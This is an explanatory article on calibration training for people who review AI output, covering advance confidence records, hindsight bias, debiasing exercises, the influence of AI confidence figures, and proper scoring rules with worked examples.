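# Calibration training for human reviewers: stating confidence in advance and scoring it against outcomes

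## What calibration is and how the training works

Calibration training teaches people to estimate how reliable their own judgements are. A trainee answers a question or decides a case, states as a percentage how sure they are, and only then learns whether they were right. After many judgements, the trainer compares the percentages with the results and shows the trainee how well they match. Psychologists have run versions of this exercise since the 1950s, and companies now sell it as a course for experts who must put numbers on uncertain claims. People who check AI output do similar work. They decide whether an answer is correct, often without being certain, and someone else acts on their decision.

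Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and their results. Stated confidence is the probability a person gives, before learning the answer, that a judgement is right. Suppose a reviewer passes ten AI-written answers and notes beside each that she is 90% sure it is correct. An expert later checks all ten and finds seven correct. The match would have been exact if nine had been correct. Instead, her average stated confidence exceeds the share she got right by 20 percentage points, a gap called overconfidence. If she had written 60% beside the same answers, she would have been underconfident by ten points.

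Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, define calibration as a match between stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers over the long run. One wrong answer at 90% therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is poorly calibrated. Even ten answers are weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated reviewer who says 90% every time will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues also simulated a person who says 80% where 70% is warranted, and 20% where 35% is warranted. They found that she could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time, even on a 100-question test.

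So the reviewer's seven out of ten is only weak evidence of overconfidence, though overconfidence is the usual error. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe a typical result in which people are right about 75% of the time when they are 90% confident. About 20% of the answers people called absolutely certain were wrong, and people were confident enough in those answers to risk money on them.

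With enough judgements, a trainer can draw a calibration curve. The trainer groups the judgements by stated confidence (for instance, 60% to 69%), calculates the share of correct judgements in each group, and plots that share against the group's average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

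### Calibration and discrimination

A person's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, retell an example from Liberman and Tversky about a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of them are boys, so the doctor's calibration is perfect, but parents learn nothing from the estimate. The doctor lacks discrimination (some researchers call it resolution), which is how well stated probabilities separate cases that turn out one way from those that turn out the other.

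Stone and Opel compare the first doctor with a second, who makes bold predictions, sometimes 0% and sometimes 100%, and is often wrong. This doctor is badly overconfident. But the babies the doctor says are certain to be boys turn out to be boys far more often than the babies the doctor says are certain to be girls. The predictions are therefore informative, and anyone who knew about the overconfidence could still use them by treating them as less certain.

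If an AI system gets 80% of its answers right, a reviewer who writes "80%" beside every answer without reading any of them will be well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that a trainee under pressure to improve her calibration may start giving the overall average for every case and stop telling cases apart. They suggested that trainers report both calibration and discrimination (how well the trainee tells cases apart) at the end of every session. A single overall score, such as the Brier score (the average squared difference between stated probabilities and what happened), is not enough, because two people can earn the same score with quite different mixtures of calibration and discrimination.

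### The training loop

Calibration training repeats one cycle.

1. The trainee judges a case, for example by accepting or rejecting an AI system's answer.
2. She states her confidence in that judgement.
3. She fixes the record, so that she cannot revise either entry afterwards.
4. She learns the outcome.
5. The trainer scores many judgements together, since no single one reveals calibration.
6. The trainee sees the result, as a calibration curve or as a figure for overconfidence.
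7. She adjusts how she turns a feeling of sureness into a number.
8. She repeats the cycle on fresh cases.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel studied 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours and has six video modules. It opens with a 20-question test, explains what overconfidence is, shows trainees their results, teaches a technique, and tests them again. Trainees answer about 200 practice questions over six tests, with feedback on each.

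The course teaches trainees exercises for adjusting their stated confidence. In the "equivalent bet" exercise, a trainee imagines choosing between two bets for the same prize. She wins the first if her answer is right, and the second if a wheel with the odds she has just stated stops in her favour. If she would rather spin the wheel, her stated confidence is too high. In a premortem, she assumes that her answer is wrong and looks for plausible reasons why.

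A short test can make a calibrated trainee look miscalibrated. In the course, the percentages a trainee gives on 20 true-or-false questions imply how many she expects to get right. For example, 20 answers at 80% imply 16 correct. Under the course's rule, she is not yet calibrated if the actual number differs from the expected one by more than two. But a perfectly calibrated person who said 80% every time would miss by more than two about one time in six, so a trainee who trusts the result may try to correct a fault she does not have.

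### Response formats

Trainers collect stated confidence in three main ways, and each suits a different kind of question.

In the half-range format, the trainee chooses between two answers and gives a confidence from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues use the example of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The scale starts at 50% because a trainee who is less than 50% sure of one answer should choose the other. A reviewer uses this format when she must accept or reject an output and say how sure she is of the verdict.

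The full-range format names an event and asks for its probability, from 0% to 100%. Weather forecasters work this way ("70% chance of rain"), and so would a reviewer who estimated the chance that an answer contains a factual error. This format can reveal a general tendency to overestimate an event's probability, which half-range questions hide. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that in 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow that were too high across most of the scale. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, which would have made their high probabilities too high and their low ones too low. They may have overestimated because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than a missed one. A reviewer who is afraid of missing an error has a similar reason to overestimate the chance of one.

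For questions with numerical answers, the trainee gives a lower and an upper limit that she is 90% sure contain the true value, such as the length of the Nile or the number of faulty citations in an AI-written literature review. Her confidence level is fixed, so she expresses more doubt by giving a wider range. Over many questions, 90% of the ranges should contain the true value, but Haran, drawing on earlier experiments, puts the usual figure at about 50%. Moore and Healy (2008) call this fault overprecision, to distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as believing oneself better than one's peers.

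### The hard-easy effect

Whether a person looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked students, trainees and experienced clinicians to judge whether each of 200 personality-test profiles came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. The students were overconfident in their first session, when they were right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, though, the three groups were underconfident, as they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

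Researchers call this pattern the hard-easy effect. By Stone and Opel's rough bands, people are overconfident when they get 50–70% of the questions right, underconfident at 80–100%, and best calibrated in between. People may notice difficulty but adjust their confidence too little. Across 16 of the Oregon experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

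Another explanation is that much of the effect is arithmetic. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that on a half-range scale someone who gets half the questions right cannot appear underconfident, because the scale starts at 50%. Someone who gets every question right likewise cannot appear overconfident. Luck adds to this. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time in the long run and always states 75% confidence. She will look underconfident in a batch where she happens to get 80% right and overconfident in one where she gets 70% right, though nothing about her has changed. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, had already warned that common analyses mix such statistical effects with psychological ones. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, then showed mathematically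 that even a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every item will display the effect across tests in almost any realistic experiment, so finding it reveals very little about the judge.

Measured overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and these mislead people who reason sensibly from what they know. Juslin and colleagues compared results from 95 groups that answered questions chosen in the usual way with results from 35 groups that answered questions drawn at random from a defined field, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds of question, but people got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points and one point respectively.

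Difficulty does not explain all of that gap. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was ten points for chosen questions and five for random ones. They also corrected part of their data for two of the statistical problems. Overconfidence fell by about six points for every ten-point rise in the share of correct answers before the correction, but by only two points afterwards, too little to distinguish from no effect.

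Keren, whom Juslin and colleagues quote, did not accept the conclusion and argued in 1997 that enough studies had found overconfidence with randomly drawn questions to show that it was real. Juslin and colleagues replied that they could not find one study that used random questions, had more than 75% of answers right, and found significant overconfidence. That seems a fair reply for the questions they reviewed, but those were all half-range questions on general knowledge, outside the professional experience of the people answering. The reply gives no reason to discount the narrow ranges that people give when they estimate numbers.

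How the reviewer with seven out of ten should interpret her result depends on where the ten answers came from. If a colleague chose them because they had fooled other reviewers, her result is weak evidence about her ordinary work, and lowering her confidence across the board might do harm. If they were a random sample of a normal day's output, and a few hundred more showed the same gap, she would need to lower her 90% confidence.

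### Kinds of feedback

A trainer can give a reviewer several kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, the trainer tells her whether each judgement was right, for example that an answer she passed was wrong. Performance feedback shows her record over many judgements, such as a calibration curve or the fact that she was right on 70% of the answers she marked as 90% confident. Environmental feedback is information about the task itself, such as which signs point to a wrong answer. Stone and Opel, who take the distinction from Benson and Önkal, give the example of telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. For someone checking AI-written answers, environmental feedback might be a lesson on how invented references tend to look.

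These kinds of feedback are likely to have different effects. A reviewer can learn from a calibration curve to write 75% where she used to write 90%, but she can't learn from it which answers are bad. A lesson on invented references can help her find bad answers, though she still has to judge how sure to be after checking. Many programmes combine the kinds (the analysts' course gave both outcome and performance feedback after its tests), so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them produced a change.

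### History

Weather forecasters were the first to study calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, graded the certainty of each of 1,951 predictions. Of those he graded "almost certain", 98.5% came true, as did 78.7% of those he graded "doubtful". Meteorologists believed for decades that this was the earliest work of its kind, until older examples came to light (Murphy, 1998, *The early history of probability forecasts*). The US weather service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1984, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*). Psychologists began studying calibration separately. In 1958 Joe and Pauline Adams published a training experiment in which people saw their calibration curves after each of five sessions, and their 1961 paper, *Realism of confidence judgments*, described a way to measure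 calibration across perception, memory and movement. Apart from Oskamp's study, almost nothing followed for ten years, and the researchers who took up the subject in the 1970s did not cite the Adamses. Much of that later work came from the Oregon Research Institute, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran the experiments behind the 1976 review, which they wrote with Lawrence Phillips of Brunel University. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) then tested training directly, and *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) brought the review up to 1980.

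## Recording confidence before the answer is known

Calibration training only works if reviewers write down their confidence before they learn the outcome. Once people know how a case turned out, they can't reliably say how sure they would have been beforehand. If a reviewer hears that an answer she passed was wrong and only then records how confident she had been, she will probably give a lower number than she would have given at the time, so her score would make her look better calibrated than she was.

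### Hindsight bias

Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes three experiments on it with students in Israel. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read the account with an added final sentence that presented a different one of the outcomes as what had happened. For three of these groups, the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the information in the passage.

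Among the English-speaking students, those who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who didn't know the outcome and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability when they believed it had happened, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points.

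A rise of this kind need not be a mistake, because news of a Gurkha victory is some evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than the account suggested. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who really didn't know it. In the third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A supervisor who looks back at a reviewer's missed error may likewise overestimate how easy it was to see.

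Fischhoff also describes a memory study he ran with Ruth Beyth that is closer to a reviewer's situation. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to the rest. Too many of the events they had originally called very unlikely took place, but a trainer who had only the remembered estimates would have missed this, because almost none of the events people remembered calling very unlikely took place.

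Errors like these would distort some measures more than others. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure of each of ten verdicts and gets seven right. If her memory later shifts nine points toward the outcome, she will recall 89% for the seven and 71% for the other three. Her average confidence rises only from 80% to about 84%. But she now appears to have been 18 points surer of her correct verdicts than of her wrong ones, when she was equally sure of all ten.

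FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found hindsight bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. Pinto reported the other failure in 2024. Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms and describe their main result in almost the same words, so they may use the same data.

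The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, at least for people reading about distant events. Trainers don't need to know it, because writing down a percentage in advance takes a few seconds and removes the problem either way. Telling people to be careful is a poor substitute. Koriat and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which neither an appeal to work harder nor an explicit warning reduced hindsight bias. Another study from the same year did reduce it, by asking people to write a short explanation of how an event that had not happened could have come about.

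### Getting an honest number

A reviewer who records her confidence in advance may still misstate what she believes. She may write 90% out of habit, or because it sounds professional. She can check the number with an equivalent bet, a choice between winning a prize if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that wins the same prize 90% of the time. If she prefers either option, 90% doesn't match her confidence, and she can find a better number by changing the wheel's odds until she has no preference.

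Suppose a reviewer rejects an AI-written answer and writes that she is 90% sure it is wrong, but finds that she would rather bet on a wheel that wins 90% of the time than on her verdict. She lowers the wheel's chance to 70% and now prefers to bet on her verdict. At 80% she has no preference, so she should record 80%.

The method works because the prize is the same for both bets. If the reviewer believes her verdict has probability *p* of being right, and the wheel wins with probability *q*, she should choose the wheel when *q* is greater than *p* and bet on her verdict when *p* is greater than *q*. That choice doesn't depend on how much she wants the prize or dislikes risk. But a reviewer who enjoys being proved right gains something extra from betting on her own verdict, so she will settle on a number that is too high.

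A trainer can also run the bet for real. The reviewer states her number first, and the trainer then picks a wheel at random, with a chance of winning anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the wheel's chance is higher than her number, she spins it. Otherwise, she wins if her verdict is right. If she is 70% sure, she does best by writing 70%. If she writes 90%, she has to rely on her verdict even when the wheel has an 80% chance of winning. If she writes 50%, she may have to spin a wheel with a 60% chance when relying on her verdict would have given her a 70% chance.

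The equivalent bet test only corrects a stated confidence that differs from what the reviewer actually believes. A reviewer who is sincerely 90% sure, but right 70% of the time, will pass the test and remain overconfident. There is also little direct evidence on how much the bet helps. The commercial course for analysts teaches it alongside several other exercises, so its effect cannot be isolated from the course's results.

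### Looking for reasons against

Koriat and colleagues tried to change the belief itself. They suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions by choosing between two answers and stating their confidence. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was. This took about three minutes per question.

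Overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8 without feedback. Average confidence dropped from 72% to 70%, and the share of correct answers rose from 63% to 67%. So more than half of the improvement came from better answers, although the rise in correct answers was not statistically significant on its own.

The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Two hundred volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For 30 more, they chose an answer and then, depending on their group, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each before stating their confidence.

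| What people wrote | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Only the people who wrote a reason against their answer improved significantly, as measured by how far their calibration curve lay from the diagonal. Their average overconfidence fell by about two points, which could have been chance. They also found the task hard, and 11 of the 66 wrote mostly supporting reasons instead. Koriat and colleagues left those 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included.

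Writing one supporting and one opposing reason did not improve calibration, which is odd because writing only an opposing reason did. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the opposing reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones. They then had 44 more people write a reason for each of the two answers before choosing between them, and calibration again did not improve. A reviewer who copies this method should therefore write only the case against her verdict, such as "the quotation looks real, but I haven't opened the source". She should expect a modest gain from a single reason. The larger gain in the first experiment came from a search that took three minutes per question, and few reviewers would have time for that on every item.

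### Before the AI's confidence is visible

A reviewer of AI output should also record her confidence before she sees how confident the system is in that output or what verdict another AI system has given. If she sees either one first, the number she writes no longer reflects her judgement alone.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that even confidence recorded before seeing an AI's answer may not be fully independent of the AI. They asked 270 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, occupation and working hours. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of those questions, and its average confidence was also 80%.

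In the middle stage, people's average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's. In the last stage, without the AI, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Whether people used the AI as an adviser, shared the decision with it or only watched it decide made no detectable difference. People recorded their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer to it, so the influence must have come from the confidence figures they had seen on earlier questions.

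For most participants, this made calibration worse. They were right 64% of the time without help, and their accuracy did not change from stage to stage. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. When Li and colleagues told people after each question whether they had been right, their confidence shifted less, and by the last stage it no longer differed significantly from its starting level.

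The experiment lacked an important control group, people who answered all 120 questions without an AI. Most people's confidence began below the AI's 80%, so if confidence simply grows with practice, it would have moved towards the AI's figure anyway. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's figure came down. But people with unusually high scores on one occasion tend to score lower on the next by chance, so this does not rule out practice as the explanation. Confidence drifted less among people who received feedback. That fits both explanations, since feedback would also curb a general rise in confidence.

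A trainer who wants to know how well a reviewer judges her own work needs the confidence she records before seeing the AI's answer. The 90 people who used the AI as an adviser gave one confidence figure before seeing its prediction and another afterwards. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points before they saw the prediction and by only 3.0 points afterwards. Some of that change is sensible, since agreement from a system that is usually right is a good reason to feel surer. But the second figure describes the joint decision of the person and the AI.

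Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied longer tasks in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan that the researchers had generated with GPT-4. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in doing so from 1 to 7. The researchers then used GPT-4 to count how many steps of a model plan each person had included.

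People asked for advice on 81% of the events. Plans written with advice included 55% of the steps, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans if they took advice, and more complete plans if they declined it, though the latter relationship was too weak to distinguish from none. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (*p* = 0.046), and the groups may have differed from the start because people chose whether to take advice.

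In the second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice, and gave it to them on two of the four events. This time, people who were more confident wrote more complete plans, and advice did not measurably change that link. Advice also did not affect how confident people felt about the last event, which everyone planned alone. This differs from the lasting drift that Li and colleagues reported, but the participants here had seen only two pieces of advice, on different kinds of event and without any confidence figures.

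Copying may explain why the link was weaker in the first study. Participants had rated their own ability to plan, but the researchers were often scoring the AI's plan. More than half of the plans written after asking for advice in that study were over 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with a quarter in the second study. Seeing the AI's version first also made people more likely to miss steps that it left out. The researchers had deleted several important steps from the advice, and in the second study people who received it included 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone.

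### What a usable record contains

A confidence figure is useful only if it refers to the same claim that someone later checks. The record should therefore include the exact claim the reviewer judged, the probability she gave it, when she gave it, and the rule for deciding whether the claim was true.

The rule for deciding whether an answer is correct is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose an AI system summarises a drug trial, and the review form asks, "Is this summary accurate?" The reviewer answers yes and writes 85%. Every figure in the summary matches the trial report, but the summary doesn't mention that the trial excluded people over 75. One expert calls it accurate, another calls it misleading, and the question includes no rule for deciding who is right.

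The choice of standard can determine whether the reviewer looks calibrated over many summaries. If she gives 85% confidence to each of 100 summaries and 85 pass a check of the figures alone, she is perfectly calibrated. But if only 60 pass a stricter check that includes omissions, she is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If the experts choose the standard after they know which summaries caused trouble, hindsight affects the scores, which recording confidence in advance was meant to prevent.

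A more precise question would be, "Does every number in this summary match the number in the trial report, allowing for rounding?" A complete record for it might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Every number in summary 214 matches the trial report, allowing for rounding |
| Probability | 85% that this is true |
| Time | 10:42 on 3 March, before the reviewer opened the AI's confidence score |
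| Rule | A second checker, who has not seen the 85%, compares every number; one mismatch makes the claim false |

The precise question covers less than the vague one. If omissions matter, the reviewer needs a separate question about them, with its own probability and rule. One such question is whether the summary mentions every group that the trial excluded.

A percentage can be ambiguous unless it is attached to a full sentence stating the claim. If a reviewer rejects an answer and writes only "80%", she may mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct or an 80% chance that she was right to reject it. Recording the time of the entry lets a trainer confirm that she chose the number before the outcome was known and before she saw the AI's confidence. If she changes her mind after seeing the AI's figure, she should add a second entry and leave the first unchanged.

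Some cases will have no clear answer, for instance because the trial report gives two different totals for the same group. The rule should state in advance how to handle them, for example by leaving them out of the score. Otherwise the reviewer can decide that a question was ambiguous after she learns she got it wrong.

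## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

After a reviewer has stated her confidence and an expert has checked her verdicts, a trainer can score the record. The choice of score matters because a reviewer can improve her result on some scores by reporting confidence she doesn't have. Luck also strongly affects every score when the record is short. For example, a reviewer might have made 100 judgements at three levels of confidence.

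| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 15 points |

The reviewer's average confidence was 75% and she was right 66% of the time, so she was overconfident by nine percentage points. That figure doesn't show that the gap widened as she became surer. Opposite errors can also cancel out, so the figure would have been zero if she had been ten points overconfident on half her judgements and ten points underconfident on the other half.

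### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the reviewer writes 80% and is right, her penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If she is wrong, it is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

| Stated confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Total penalty |
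|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 10.00 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 8.80 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 3.65 |

The penalties add up to 22.45, so her Brier score over 100 judgements is 0.2245. Lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who writes 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The reviewer has done only slightly better than that. (Some publications add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score and would make hers 0.449.)

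### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a person gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The proof takes one line. Let *p* be the probability that the reviewer believes and *q* the one she writes. She expects to be right with probability *p*, so her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

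The number she writes doesn't affect the first term, and the second falls to its minimum of zero when *q* equals *p*. If she is 70% sure and writes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she writes 90%, it is 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is the square of her 20-point misstatement. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives the general version for any number of outcomes, where the extra penalty for a wrong forecast is its squared distance from the true probabilities.

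The penalty has to use the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With the plain difference, a reviewer who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for writing 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty about everything.

If the reviewer's confidence levels of 60%, 80% and 95% had all been accurate, the same formula would give an expected Brier score of 0.1695, well below the 0.2245 she received.

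### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variability.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the formulas. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right at each confidence level, weighted by the proportion of judgements at that level. Discrimination is the same weighted average, but of the squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. Outcome variability is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong.

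| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.60)² = 0.00100 | 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.66)² = 0.00484 |
| 80% | 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.00400 | 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.66)² = 0.00064 |
| 95% | 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.95)² = 0.00450 | 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.66)² = 0.00392 |
| Total | 0.0095 | 0.0094 |

Outcome variability is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, and 0.0095 − 0.0094 + 0.2244 gives back 0.2245.

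Siegert shows that outcome variability is the score of a constant forecast and that the other two parts are differences between scores, which makes these small numbers easier to interpret. If the reviewer had written 66% beside every verdict, she would have scored 0.2244, which is the outcome variability. If she had kept the same three groups but written 55%, 70% and 80%, she would have scored 0.2150. The improvement from 0.2244 to 0.2150 is her discrimination, which comes from telling her stronger verdicts from her weaker ones. The loss from 0.2150 to her actual score of 0.2245 is her calibration error, which comes from attaching the wrong numbers to those groups.

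For this reviewer the two almost exactly cancel. By this score, taking her numbers literally would have worked no better than knowing only that she is right about two-thirds of the time. Her sorting is still useful. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, point out that a statistician can always correct calibration afterwards in principle, but can't add discrimination that way. A manager could read her "95%" as 80%, but no such adjustment would show which four of those 20 verdicts were wrong.

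Stone and Opel note that outcome variability is outside the judge's control as long as someone else defines the event, as when a forecaster gives the chance of rain. But here the event is "my verdict is right", so the reviewer changes the variability whenever she becomes more accurate. If she were right 90% of the time, it would be 0.09 instead of 0.2244. Reviewing easier answers would also reduce it, so a trainer shouldn't rank two reviewers by Brier score unless they judged the same cases or comparable ones.

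The trainer could instead score the probability that the AI's answer is correct, so a rejection at 80% confidence becomes a 20% probability. The squared errors and their total stay the same, but the three parts of the total can change because the outcome is now whether the AI's answer is correct rather than whether the reviewer's verdict is.

### The logarithmic score and Greenberg's rule

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the probability that the person gave to what actually happened. With *p* as her stated confidence and ln as the natural logarithm, the penalty is

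−ln(*p*) if she is right, and −ln(1 − *p*) if she is wrong.

The reviewer's average logarithmic penalty is 0.661, against 0.693 for writing 50% every time and 0.641 for writing 66% every time. She did clearly worse than a constant 66% by this measure, whereas the Brier scores were nearly level. The measures differ because the logarithmic penalty for a wrong verdict has no upper limit. It is 3.0 at 95% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

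If the cases are independent, the person with the lower total logarithmic penalty gave a higher probability to the actual sequence of outcomes. The probability she gave to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities she gave to each outcome that occurred, and adding the logarithms of those probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them.

A proper scoring rule can still be a poor score to show a beginner. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) describes the scoring he chose for an online training app that shows people their points immediately after each prediction. In user tests, people expected higher numbers to be better, a gain to mean they were right, and zero to mean they had expressed no opinion. Common proper rules violate these expectations. Under the standard quadratic rule, a Brier score rescaled so that higher is better, a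 person who is 70% sure and wrong still gains 0.02 points. Under the logarithmic rule, one wrong answer given with near certainty can ruin a beginner's total for a very long time.

Greenberg's "Practical" rule shifts and stretches a proper score to meet those expectations. For questions with two options, he starts from the logarithmic score and gives

10 × ln(2*p*) / ln(1.98) points if the person is right, and

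10 × ln(2(1 − *p*)) / ln(1.98) points if she is wrong.

The 1.98 is twice 0.99, because the app doesn't accept confidence above 99%. The highest possible gain is 10 points.

| Stated confidence | Points when right | Points when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| 80% | +6.9 | −13.4 |
| 95% | +9.4 | −33.7 |
| 99% | +10.0 | −57.3 |

The rule remains proper for anyone whose true confidence is between 50% and 99%, but someone who is 99.9% sure has to write 99%. Greenberg accepts this partly because a trainee would need an unrealistic number of practice questions to learn to recognize a one-in-a-thousand chance.

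Even so, a positive points total can mislead a learner by looking like success. The reviewer would have earned about 47 points on her 100 judgements, including 15.5 on the 20 she marked 95%. If she had marked those 20 at 80%, they would have earned her 56 points. The points alone don't show her this, so she needs her calibration curve to find out which confidence levels to change.

Greenberg also suspects that people who lose heavily on a confident mistake become too timid. His own rule may have this effect, since one mistake at 99% cancels the points from nearly six perfect answers. He bases his design on user tests but reports no figures from them, and he doesn't compare how quickly people learn under different rules. Showing that a rule is proper also doesn't establish whether score feedback improves calibration.

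Ranges need their own scoring rule. Greenberg describes a proper rule in which the penalty for a 90% range is 5% of its width, plus the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Suppose a reviewer estimates that a literature review contains 2 to 12 faulty citations, and it contains 15. Her penalty is 0.5 for the width and 3 for the miss. Raising the upper limit by one would have added 0.05 to her penalty for the extra width, and subtracted 1 if the true number lay above the limit. Raising it therefore lowers her expected penalty whenever she thinks the chance of that is above 5%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so an honest 90% range gives her the best expected score.

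Greenberg's testers found this rule confusing too, because a person can lose points even when her range contains the answer. He replaced it with rules that give the most points when the true value lies in the middle of a narrow range. The new rules are easier to understand, but he acknowledges that they are not proper scoring rules.

### How much of a record is luck

A calibrated person who states 95% confidence in 20 verdicts will get 16 or fewer right only about 1.6% of the time. So the reviewer's results at 95%, her worst group, are fairly good evidence that her 95% is too high. Her other groups are much weaker evidence of overconfidence. A calibrated person would get 28 or fewer of 40 verdicts right at 80% confidence about 9% of the time, and 22 or fewer of 40 right at 60% about 31% of the time.

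The 1.6% also slightly overstates the evidence, because the trainer picked the most striking of three groups, and the chance that at least one of three would show a fluke that rare is nearly 5%. He avoids that problem by testing the whole record at once. A calibrated person who stated the same confidence levels would expect to get 75 right, and would get 66 or fewer about 2% of the time. The record is therefore evidence that she is overconfident, but it can't establish how overconfident she is at each level.

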